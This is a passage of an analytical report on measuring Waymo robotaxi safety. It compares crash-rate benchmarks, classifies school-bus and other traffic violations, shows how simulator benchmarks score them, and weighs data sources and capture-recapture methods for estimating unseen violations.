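Austin is the simpler case. The institute counted two crashes in 555,000 miles, and the interval around that rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. The paper reports 3% higher, which matches the rounded rates. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, with about 11 injury crashes.

San Francisco is more informative, because 25 crashes are enough to support some conclusions. Part of the gap comes from the kind of crash counted, since for injury crashes alone the institute's data put Waymo's rate 76% lower there, based on five crashes. Most of the rest comes from different estimates of how often human drivers crash. The next table gives each side's estimate of human injury crashes per million miles. The middle column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes so that it can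 be compared with the institute's figure.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources give nearly the same human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure for human drivers is more than three times the institute's. The sources cover different years, but geography is the more likely explanation. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars at the time kept roughly to San Francisco County. Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the streets its cars use. That choice seems better for a car that spends its day in the city, so the 35% is probably too low. But the 90% depends heavily on a model of where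 people crash, so it is not a direct measurement.

San Francisco accounts for most of the headline 82% reduction. The city supplied 30% of Waymo's miles, but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers and 59% of the overall reduction of 841 crashes. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be 73%. The 82% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a new city, and it can change with the mix of cities even if the cars drive the same way.

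The benchmark changes too. An earlier version of the data page gave Waymo a rate of 0.74, compared with an overall benchmark of 3.97 and a San Francisco benchmark of 7.91. The San Francisco benchmark has since fallen by 15%, probably more because Waymo's service spread into calmer parts of the Bay Area than because San Franciscans became better drivers.

Road types cause a similar problem. Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets and considers its freeway mileage still too limited for a comparison. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for freeways, which would let the company report freeway and surface-street results separately. Surface streets also vary widely. In the institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by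 speed limit, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower roads.

### Old software in a new figure

Waymo pools all its driverless miles since the service began, across every software release, because smaller subsets contain fewer crashes and give wider confidence intervals. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the technology has helped so far, but it is less helpful for judging how a car will drive past a school tomorrow.

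Subtracting one release from the next gives an estimate of the crash rate for the miles between them. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported that the fleet had driven 127 million miles through September 2025. If the earlier rate of 0.74 belongs to that release, as seems likely, Waymo had about 94 injury crashes by then. The other 89 came in the next 144 million miles, a rate of roughly 0.62 per million. Recent driving thus looks somewhat better than the pooled 0.67, though changes of method between releases could account for part of the difference.

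The same subtraction shows how little a single release affects the pooled rate. The total had reached 170.7 million miles by the end of December 2025, according to Waymo, so the fleet drove about 44 million in the last quarter of the year. The software that pulled away from stopped school buses too early was on the road from mid-September to mid-November. At that pace it drove roughly 25 to 30 million miles, a tenth of today's total. If that release had doubled the rate of injury crashes everywhere it drove, the pooled rate would now be about 0.74 instead of 0.67, and the headline reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. Waymo's internal monitoring would have shown a fault that serious much earlier, but the change in the published figure would have looked like noise.

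The institute's study can't help with this release at all, because its data end in December 2024, eight months before the software existed.

### How far the evidence goes

The reduction in crashes is real and large, and much of it remains when the doubtful choices are made against Waymo. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers the reduction from 82% to 74%. To allow for empty cars, one can assume that all of Waymo's crashes injured people as often as those of the occupied cars in Jang's sample. This raises Waymo's injury rate by about 56% and, with the correction left in, lowers the reduction to 72%. Making both changes leaves a reduction of 59%. The test is crude, since Jang's sample is older and includes other companies, but a reduction that remains after it is unlikely to be an artifact of how the crashes were counted. The airbag figures and the institute's count also support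 this conclusion.

This evidence supports a claim only about collisions, for one company, in the cities and conditions where it has driven. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a robotaxi service safe. Waymo also separates these statistics from the question of whether its cars are "safe enough", which it answers through an internal process before each release.

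The crash figures don't include rule violations that end without contact. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 types, such as intersection, single-vehicle and pedestrian, and none corresponds to a traffic rule.

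## Sorting violations into classes

Before counting violations, an evaluator must decide which ones belong together. The evaluator can sort them by the rule the car broke, the situation it was in, or the mechanism inside the system that led it to break the rule. This choice is part of the reason Waymo could report 12 citations for its school bus fault while Austin's school district had 19 violations on video.

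### Rule, situation and mechanism

Outsiders can sort violations by rule without the company's help. A bus camera records that a car passed an extended stop arm, whatever software the car was running, and human drivers' violations can be counted the same way because they have to obey the same law. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the form that opened the school bus investigation, describes the problem by rule, as violations "relating to stopping when encountering a school bus." But knowing which rule a car broke does little to explain what went wrong. The Atlanta car, which came out of a side street, may have failed for a different reason from a car that meets a bus head-on.

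Sorting by situation groups violations that happen in the same kind of place or at the same kind of moment, whichever rule they break. Education Week (2026) reported that after a Waymo car hit a girl near her school in Santa Monica, NHTSA said it would examine how the cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, especially at drop-off and pick-up times. That covers more than speed limits.

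A company can also keep its cars out of a situation before it understands the fault. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software "may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones" (NHTSA, 2026). According to the recall report (Waymo, 2026), the company had already restricted freeway driving until it could find the root causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. Austin's school district had sought a similar precaution when it asked for the cars to stay off the road during bus hours.

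Engineers need to know the mechanism behind a violation, because that is what a software update changes. But usually only the company can identify it, and two mechanisms can produce the same violation. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. According to the NTSB, the car then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but correcting how the software treats priority vehicles would not correct a wrong answer from a remote agent.

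For someone outside the company, then, the rule and the situation together best define a class of violations. The mechanism is worth recording for each event when somebody knows it, but it shouldn't determine whether the event belongs to the class.

### How NHTSA defined the school bus problem

The information request that NHTSA (2025) sent to Waymo is a good model. The agency asked about a "subject behavior" that covers four ways of passing a school bus:

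- passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, for example by starting to extend its stop arm;
- passing a bus that is loading or unloading;
- passing a bus that is finishing loading or unloading;
- passing a bus at any time while its stop arm is out.

The first three classes follow the stages of a bus's stop, and the last depends only on the arm. The classes overlap, so a single pass can fit two of them, but it is still one incident. They also include some lawful passes, since a car may sometimes legally pass a bus that is only preparing to stop. Including these is sensible in an investigation because a car that misjudges the beginning or end of a stop may have the same fault as one that passes in the middle. An investigator can remove the lawful passes later but can't add them back if they were never collected.

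NHTSA also asked for every instance in which Waymo knew of an *allegation* of this behaviour, so Waymo couldn't shrink the class by deciding that a car had done nothing wrong. The agency's definition of the system includes related systems "on or off the vehicle", which is broad enough to cover the remote agent in Michigan. NHTSA asked about causes and failure mechanisms in a separate question, so Waymo still had to list unexplained incidents.

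The definition covers only Waymo's fifth-generation system, so it would exclude a newer generation that passed school buses in exactly the same way. If a parent complains about an incident and a Waymo employee also files a report on it, NHTSA wants both counted. The counts therefore show how Waymo learned of its problems, but their total would overstate the number of violations.

### Writing a rule as a test

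A class of violations is testable if two people watching the same recording, or a program reading the car's logs, would agree on whether an event belongs in it. Traffic law is often too vague for that. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined." The paper rewrites the legal rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and tests the result on a public dataset. Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added symbols for time, such as "always" and "at the next moment".

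*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) gives a general pattern for such rules: always, if some condition holds now, then some other condition must hold at the next moment. The core of the school bus rule fits the pattern well:

□ ( signals(*b*) ∧ before(*c*, *b*) → N before(*c*, *b*) )

Here *c* is the car and *b* is the bus. The box means "always", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and N means "at the next moment". The condition signals(*b*) is true when the bus is standing with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The condition before(*c*, *b*) is true as long as no part of the car has drawn level with the bus on the road where the bus is standing.

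Whenever a stopped bus is showing its signals and the car has not yet reached it, the car must still not have reached it a moment later.

The formula detects both patterns in the Austin videos. A car that stops, waits a few seconds and steers round the bus breaks the rule when its front bumper draws level with the bus. A car that passes the first stop arm also breaks the rule, even if it then stops beside the bus. Stop signs need a different test. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) provides one by formalising the British rule that drivers must stop behind the line. An evaluator who reused that test for school buses would miss many of the cars that stopped but pulled away too early.

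Writing the rule down also forces some decisions that the everyday version leaves open. Suppose the red lights come on when the car is 20 metres away. At 35 mph, the limit on East Oltorf Street, a car that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop, so the formula would count a violation that the car could not avoid. The evaluator has to exclude cases like this with a stated braking rate, preferably chosen before seeing how many violations it removes. Texas law also lets a driver go when the bus driver waves the car on, which the formula does not account for. Detecting a car that keeps creeping towards the bus without ever stopping would take a second formula.

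*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that temporal logic can also measure by how much a car kept or broke a rule. For the school bus rule, the measure could be the car's smallest distance from the bus while the signals were on, counted as negative once the car had drawn level. A car that stopped six metres short would get +6, one that went half a metre too far would get −0.5, and one that drove the length of a 12-metre bus would get −12. The last two violations belong in the same class but shouldn't be treated as equally serious.

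Writing rules formally can also reveal conflicts between them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) does this by representing rules as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. A similar check might have shown Waymo that "don't hold up a priority vehicle" and "stay stopped for a school bus" can require opposite actions from the same car. It probably wouldn't have shown that a new prediction method was about to make the conflict common.

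### Breaches with an excuse

Some apparent violations are good driving. If a stalled car blocks the lane, a robotaxi can wait for a tow truck or cross the centre line to get round it. Texas law allows the crossing if the driver yields to oncoming traffic. A program that flagged every crossed line would therefore record many correct manoeuvres as violations.

One remedy is to write the exception into the rule, which works until there are too many exceptions. Another is to rank the rules. Engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed this in 2019 under the name *rulebook*. Each rule in a rulebook has a score for how badly a path breaks it, with zero for a path that doesn't. To choose between two paths, the software compares them on the highest-ranked rule first and considers a lower rule only if the paths tie on every rule above it. Some rules can be left unranked relative to each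 other. The 2025 survey describes related methods that relax lower-priority rules when necessary.

The table shows an invented rulebook of four rules, ranked from left to right, and a 1 marks a breach. We assume there is no oncoming traffic.

| Path | Hit nobody | Don't pass a signalling school bus | Don't stay stuck behind an obstacle | Don't cross the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled car: wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
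| Stalled car: go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| School bus: wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| School bus: go round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When rules are ranked, a vehicle behind a stalled car should go around it because staying stuck is the worse violation, while a vehicle behind a stopped school bus should wait. Waymo's fix for its school bus fault resembles a change in such a ranking, since it prioritized staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way, although the company hasn't said that it uses a rulebook.

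An evaluator can use the same ranking to decide whether a violation is excusable. It is excusable if every other path open to the car would have broken a more important rule. By this test, going round a stalled car is excusable, but the Waymo cars in Atlanta that crossed a double yellow line to get round stopped school buses had no excuse, because they could have waited.

A strict ranking of rules gives any improvement on a higher rule more weight than any amount of harm under a lower one, so a tiny reduction in collision risk could justify driving a mile on the wrong side of the line. The car's own interpretation of the scene also can't establish the excuse, because software that mistook a loading school bus for a stalled one would produce an excuse that looked valid every time it drove past. Excused breaches should stay in the file under their own label so that someone can check them against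 the video.

### How fine the classes should be

The invented fleet encountered 2,000 stopped school buses and passed 200 of them illegally. If in 100 of those encounters the car came out of a side street next to the bus, as in Atlanta, and drove on every time, then the other 1,900 encounters produced the other 100 passes, a rate of about 5%. A single class, "passed a school bus", would show a rate of 10%, which matches neither the 100% rate at side streets nor the 5% rate elsewhere. If the company then fixed everything except the side streets, the combined rate would fall by half and look like solid progress, but a child at one of those corners would be in as much danger as before.

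Dividing too finely causes the opposite problem. Splitting the 2,000 encounters by three directions of approach, three road layouts, day or night, and four stages of the bus stop gives 72 classes with about 28 encounters each. Even if the cars passed one bus in ten in every class, each class would have about a 5% chance of showing no violations. About four of the 72 would look clean by chance, and a company could truthfully announce that it had found no violations in them.

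A reasonable compromise is to make a separate class where the law or the danger differs, and to record other differences as details of each event. If the file gives the direction, road layout, time and software version for every encounter, an evaluator can split or merge classes later without watching the videos again. But evaluators should settle the main classes before they start counting, because anyone who draws the boundaries afterwards can nearly always find a grouping that makes the fleet look good or bad.

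### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations and the letter from Austin ISD (2025) lists 19 violations because Waymo and the district counted different classes of violation.

| Count | Whose | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations it tied to the software fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 12 | Austin ISD | Passes found before its letter of 29 October | From the start of term |
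| 19 | Austin ISD | All passes found by 20 November | 19 August to 14 November 2025 |
| 24 | Austin ISD | All passes in a later count | From the start of term |

The two twelves are a coincidence. Waymo's last citation dates from 14 November, more than two weeks after the district sent its October letter.

Waymo defines its class of violations by mechanism, while the district defines its class by outcome. The district's classification also requires human judgment, but not knowledge of why the car drove on. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the camera system flags possible violations, staff at the vendor, Bus Patrol, filter out what they don't consider offences under Texas law, and the district's police make the final decision.

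At least seven of the 19 Austin passes can't be among Waymo's 12 citations. The number could be higher, because Waymo doesn't say that all 12 came from Austin, and Atlanta's police had also sent it notices. If three of the 12 were from Atlanta, the number would be ten.

Some of the 19 passes may predate the fault. NewsNation reports that the district's cameras had caught them "since the first week of school", which began on 19 August. The faulty release didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so any pass in that first week almost certainly involved earlier software. But 19 August may be when the district's count begins, not the date of the first pass. Matching the date of each pass with the car's software version would show which ones predate the fault.

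Waymo's own class is also larger than the 12. The first event the company traced to the fault, on 22 September, brought no citation, and there may have been others that no camera recorded.

The difference between the classes became more important after the update. Once the last car had the new software on 17 November, Waymo had grounds to regard its mechanism class as closed. The outcome class stayed open, and the district's count rose from 19 to 24. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA's recall query is also meant to determine what caused the incidents that followed. If the causes are new, Waymo will have been right that it removed the fault it described, even though its cars kept passing school buses. A file on the case therefore needs a separate entry for each class. Evidence about the software can close the mechanism entry, but closing the outcome entry requires evidence of how the cars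 behave at stopped buses.

### How benchmarks merge the classes again

Researchers who test driving software in simulation often sort violations carefully and then combine them into one score. The public leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, does this. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, the score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The penalty factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. The final driving score is the average over all routes.

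Suppose one route in ten has a red light. Software that runs every red light and otherwise drives perfectly scores 100 on nine routes and 70 on the tenth, so it averages 97 even though its violation rate per encounter is 100%. Other software that obeys every light but stops 4% short of the end of each route scores 96 and ranks lower.

Making the penalty harsher doesn't lower the score much. If a share *f* of the routes has one red light and running it multiplies the score by *c*, the average is 100 × (1 − *f*(1 − *c*)), so with *f* = 0.1, even a factor of 0.5 leaves the software with 95. The number of lights matters more. With three on every route and a factor of 0.7, the same software would score about 34. Like the headline crash rate, the driving score depends on how often the situation comes up, and here the route designers decide that. Breaking a rule that isn't on the list of infractions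 doesn't lower the score, and CARLA's list has no entry for school buses.

The leaderboard also publishes a separate rate per kilometre driven for each type of infraction. These rates keep the classes separate but bring back the problem of dividing by distance.

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving, is stricter about red lights. The software plans the next four seconds of driving, and in the version introduced in 2025, a plan that runs a red light scores zero for that scene. But NAVSIM still averages scores across scenes, so otherwise perfect software that ran every red light would get about 99 out of 100 if lights mattered in one scene in a hundred. The 2025 version also waives a penalty when the human driver in the recording committed the same breach. This usefully excuses a car that goes round an obstacle, but it also excuses a plan that copies a human's mistake. The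 four-second limit can also hide violations. A car that stopped correctly for a school bus but pulled away after ten seconds, with the stop arm still out, could have a clean result.

Bench2Drive, another benchmark that runs in CARLA, separates situations more clearly. It has 220 short routes, five built around each of 44 situations, and reports an overall score as well as results for five broad abilities, such as merging and giving way. Software that fails in a given situation one time in ten would complete all five routes for that situation without a mistake 59% of the time.

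## Finding violations that caused no crash

A robotaxi crash leaves damage and often a police file, and federal rules may require the company to report it. When a robotaxi drives past a loading school bus without hitting anything, the only evidence is whatever a camera, a bystander or the car itself happened to record, and someone has to check those recordings to find the violation. In Austin, the first recordings existed for weeks before anyone looked at them.

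### Cameras on school buses

The Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. The cameras recorded the Waymo passes that the bus drivers never reported. The district found these only when it reviewed the footage after the Atlanta case.

Nobody noticed the pattern sooner, probably because so many other drivers pass school buses illegally. The district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025, NewsNation reported, or about 13 per bus. Waymo's 19 passes were about one in 350 of these. A bus driver who is watching children and sees cars go by illegally most weeks has little reason to report one more, and may not notice that nobody is at the wheel. A programme that mails a fine to each car's owner handles passes one at a time, so the pattern appeared only when people looked for one company's cars across all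 the records.

Any district with stop-arm cameras can run the same search, and Waymo doesn't control whether the videos are released. But the cameras miss violations at buses that don't have them, such as those of a neighbouring district or a private school, and the footage can't show what the car detected or which software it was running.

### Police citations

Police officers can cite a driverless car for a violation they see, but in Austin they rarely do. The city's police had issued six citations to autonomous cars for moving violations, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). The school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo alone while enforcing a single rule.

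Paperwork explains much of the difference. Bray (2025) told Austin's transport commission in *Autonomous Vehicle Update* that the city can cite these cars for moving violations "but not by giving them a ticket". An officer has to swear an affidavit describing the violation and submit it to the municipal court, which must then work out which company representative to summon. A ticket for a human driver takes a few minutes. The six citations are therefore a better measure of how often officers found the procedure worth the trouble than of how the cars drive.

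Citations can also overstate violations. Waymo contests some of them, and InsideEVs reports that two of its Austin cases were dismissed through a plea bargain. Camera tickets can mislead because a number plate identifies a car's owner, not who or what was driving. In New York, Waymo's testing permits expired on 1 April 2026 and humans took over the driving. Streetsblog NYC (2026) then found nine speeding tickets in under five weeks for a single Waymo car. An analyst searching the city's records by plate would attribute all nine to the software.

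### California's notice of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, any peace officer in California, including city police and the California Highway Patrol, has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which holds the manufacturer responsible for a driverless car's violation. Under the California DMV's procedure, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.

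The company has 72 hours after receiving the notice to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. The officer must also confirm that the automated driving was on, so these notices avoid New York's problem with number plates.

The weak point is that the DMV relies on the company to submit evidence against itself. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice and have no clear way to check whether the company submitted it. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the deadline, but only if it learns that the notice exists. An outside evaluator could ask police departments for any copies they keep and compare them with the DMV's file.

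According to the briefing paper, the DMV can investigate a notice by demanding the car's video of the incident and data on its speed, braking and steering. The violation itself carries no set penalty. The DMV's only formal option used to be taking away a company's permit, but new rules adopted in April 2026 also let it reduce the company's fleet, hours or area, keep its cars off certain types of road, or require a test driver on board.

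How many notices police have issued is unclear. Five months after the system began, the DMV doesn't appear to have published a count.

On 11 November 2026 the department used its new powers to bar Waymo from California's freeways because of what it called "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Three Waymo cars had just entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing there (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo car appeared to try to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The officers could have issued a notice on the spot, but neither their agency nor the DMV seems to have said whether they did.

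### Parking tickets

Parking violations are the easiest to sort because each ticket records the type of offence and the place. Parking tickets are also simpler to issue in Austin, where the fine is tied to the vehicle and the officer can leave the ticket under the windscreen wiper.

Waymo had received 83 parking tickets in Austin by mid-July 2026, including 64 for stopping in tow-away zones. Another 13 were for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. The figures come from city records that The Wall Street Journal obtained and Carscoops summarised in *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*.

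But those three figures add up to 86, and there was also a $519 fine for using a disabled driver's space. InsideEVs gives 63 tow-away tickets instead of 64, which still puts the sum above the reported total. Some tickets may list two offences. A more serious discrepancy is that Axios, also using city information, counted only 20 Waymo parking tickets from November 2024 to the end of May 2026. Unless Waymo received about 60 more in the next six weeks, the two searches must have covered different records. The disabled-space fine dates from September 2024, before the period Axios covered, but one early ticket can't explain a gap of 63. Anyone who wants to rely on the Austin numbers should request the individual tickets, with the plate, date, offence and location of each.

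San Francisco has far more data. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets there in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The weekly average rose from about 80 to about 145. Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew by roughly half between August 2025 and September 2026, which accounts for much of the increase but perhaps not all of it.

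Gazetteer SF got its figures from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which also publishes *Parking Citations & Fines*, a daily-updated dataset of all the city's parking tickets. To find one company's tickets in it, an analyst needs a way to identify that company's cars.

The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was parking in stands reserved for buses and other specific vehicles, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). The ticket locations are even more useful, because they show where an evaluator could observe the behaviour in person. A single address near Fisherman's Wharf, 85 North Point Street, accounts for 577 tickets, or about one a day for a year and a half. Another 369 came from 150 Beach Street, two blocks away.

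Clusters like these may indicate a software fault. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* calls the 64 tickets a sign of a "system-level bug". That may be right, but the ticket counts alone don't establish it, because they also depend on where parking officers patrol. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, offers another explanation, that the cars stop where passengers have ordered them and San Francisco has hardly any legal kerb space. Both explanations could be true, since a company can choose its pick-up points. But if Herger is right, the remedy may be to change the pick-up points or the city's kerb space more than how the cars drive.

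Tickets also miss most short stops. A robotaxi that blocks a bike lane for a minute while someone gets in has usually left before an officer can write a ticket, so the records probably over-represent longer stops.

### Riders, bystanders and complaint lines

Members of the public can record violations that no official was looking for. The Atlanta school bus case began that way, and a driver filmed the car on Interstate 280. Maxwell (2026) described that video in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* on the day the DMV's order took effect, when the Highway Patrol had not yet commented. A video is good evidence that something happened, but people film and share what looks alarming, so a video of a car rolling slowly past a bus on an empty street is unlikely to go viral.

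Complaint lines also collect less serious cases. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Austin staff compile an incident log from other city departments and calls to the city's non-emergency number, and that by March 2026 it listed 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023. These range from collisions to ignoring police directions. The city warns in *Autonomous Vehicles* that it hasn't validated the reports and that the log may be incomplete. According to Bray's slides, the city uses the log to find where problems occur and whether there is a pattern. That is a sensible use, but 230 isn't a reliable count of how many times something went wrong.

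During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's paper, while the city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, or about once for every 50 stops. A call could concern several cars, and many cars no doubt moved off by themselves, but someone who had only the dispatchers' records would have greatly underestimated the number of stops.

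### The company's own records

Waymo can search recordings from its whole fleet, and it knows which software each car was running. Through its monitoring, it found at least one case in which a car passed a school bus and was not cited.

An automated search of the logs can still miss violations if it relies on how the car's software classified the scene. Suppose engineers search for every time a car passed a school bus that the software had classified as showing its signals. If the lights and stop sign were out of view in Atlanta, as Waymo said, that search would miss the Atlanta pass. A better method is to find every pass of a school bus, whether or not the software detected signals, and have people watch a random sample.

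The company also decides what to look for and how much to publish. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" around school buses since its software update. Outsiders can't check that claim without the underlying counts.

Remote assistance logs cover a narrower set of events, those in which a car requested advice from a human. Audacy reported that a remote agent had directed the January 2026 pass in Austin, which makes the agent sound more responsible than the National Transportation Safety Board's account, in which the agent wrongly answered a question from the car. The log is the best evidence for settling such a difference because it contains the exact question and answer. An evaluator with access to it could check every answer about a school bus against the video. But the log omits cases in which a car misjudged a bus without requesting advice.

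Federal investigators can force a company to hand over its records. In December 2025, NHTSA demanded Waymo's records of complaints, internal field reports, lawsuits and citations about school buses from the previous three years. For incidents without a reportable crash, it demanded the car's video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after, which is long enough to show many cars that stop and then leave too early. It also asked for a rendering of the car's planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users, with a brief explanation of each decision.

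An outsider would need legal powers to get all that. But the request covers only incidents that Waymo already knows about, through an allegation or its own monitoring, so it misses any pass that nobody noticed. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of their answers confidential.

### Estimating what nobody saw

Comparing two incomplete lists of the same events can give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of the next catch is marked.

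The following numbers are invented. In one school term, bus cameras record 20 illegal passes and the company's logs contain 30. By matching dates, times and places, an analyst finds 12 passes on both lists. The cameras therefore recorded 12 of the 30 logged passes, or 40%. If they recorded the same share of all passes, their 20 are 40% of the total, and the total is

20 × 30 ÷ 12 = 50.

| | In the company's logs | Not in the logs |
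|---|---|---|
| On camera | 12 | 8 |
| Not on camera | 18 | 12 (estimated) |

The two lists contain 38 different passes, so the estimate implies that another 12 went unrecorded. This figure is rough. A standard small-sample correction gives a total of 49, with a 95% interval that extends to about 61. Matching errors also matter, since finding only 11 of the 12 shared passes would raise the simple estimate to about 55.

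Both lists have to cover the same violation class, place and period. They also have to be independent, meaning that being recorded by a camera makes a pass no more or less likely to appear in the logs. Independence is hard to achieve, and the result is biased without it.

This method fails most obviously when one source copies entries from the other. Suppose that four of the 12 shared passes are in the company's logs only because the school district sent in the videos. Those four entries make the cameras look more thorough than they were. Without them, the logs contain 26 passes and the overlap is eight, so the estimate rises to 20 × 26 ÷ 8 = 65.

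The estimate is also too low when the same passes are hard for both sources to detect, even if nobody copies anything. Suppose there are 100 passes, 50 in clear daylight and 50 in rain or darkness. The cameras and the logs each pick up 80% of the daylight passes and 20% of the others, independently within each group. Each list then has 50 passes, 40 from daylight and 10 from bad conditions, and the two lists share 34 (32 and 2). The estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74. In this example, estimating the groups separately corrects the error. Daylight gives 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50 and bad conditions give 10 × 10 ÷ 2 = 50, for a total of 100.

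Both sources may be unable to record some passes, such as those where the bus has no camera and the car fails to recognise its signals. If there were 30 of these on top of the original 50, the counts would still be 20, 30 and 12, and the estimate would still be 50 although the true number was 80. A third list, such as complaints from parents, can help uncover this gap if parents can see passes that the other two sources miss.

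The estimate can also be too high. If the company's staff skip passes for which they have already received a citation, fewer passes appear on both lists. With six shared passes instead of 12, and the list totals unchanged, the estimate doubles to 100.

When two sources record the same conspicuous events, the estimate they give is usually too low. An evaluator should treat it as a probable minimum unless there is reason to think that an event in one source is less likely to appear in the other.

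Outsiders can't yet make this estimate for Waymo. The Austin district has its videos, but the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report can't serve as a second list, because citations for passing school buses come largely from the same kind of camera. NHTSA is in a better position because it asked Waymo for the time and coordinates of every incident and how the company first learned of it. The agency could set aside the incidents Waymo knew about only from the district and match the rest against the videos.

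## Calculating a violation rate and comparing it with human drivers

To compare Austin's 19 illegal passes with another month, another city or human drivers, an evaluator needs a rate:

violation rate per encounter = violations ÷ encounters

The counts of violations and bus encounters must cover the same violation class, place, period and software. Unlike a rate per mile, the rate per encounter doesn't fall when a company adds night driving. It changes only if the cars behave differently or meet buses in easier or harder situations.

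The violation rate depends on which encounters are counted. Suppose a fleet comes up to 1,000 signalling buses, finds another vehicle already waiting in front 600 times, and passes ten buses. Its rate is 1% over all 1,000 encounters, but 2.5% over the 400 in which the road ahead was clear and stopping depended on its own decision. The second figure is closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

The cars' own logs can also undercount encounters. Suppose the cars meet 2,000 signalling buses. They recognise 1,980 and pass five of those, but fail to recognise the other 20 and pass 14. The true violation rate is 0.95%, but a search of the logs for recognised buses gives 0.25%. Matching the cars' positions with an independent record of where the buses stopped would give a count that doesn't depend on what the cars recognised. Such a record may exist. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on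 autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the Austin school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

### What Waymo has disclosed about encounters

NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but Waymo's answer doesn't appear to be public. In a separate investigation of how the cars behave in school zones, the agency asked how often each car had driven through one, and the public copy of Waymo's reply is blank under that question. The number of violations is also only partly public. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the document that opened the recall query marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

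Even if the answer had been public, nobody could have used it to calculate violation rates before and after the fix, because NHTSA asked for one lifetime total per car, without a breakdown by date or software version. The letter also doesn't define "encountered" or "stopped", so the totals could include buses waiting at red lights.

Waymo could probably supply a better estimate of its violation rate. According to its recall report to NHTSA, its engineers found the school bus fault while analysing "increased rates" of illegal passes, so the company evidently tracks some kind of rate.

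The closest thing to a public denominator comes from Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, who told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters every single week" (CBS News, *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*). That could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and he didn't say how many of the buses had their signals on.

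### One city's violations and every city's miles

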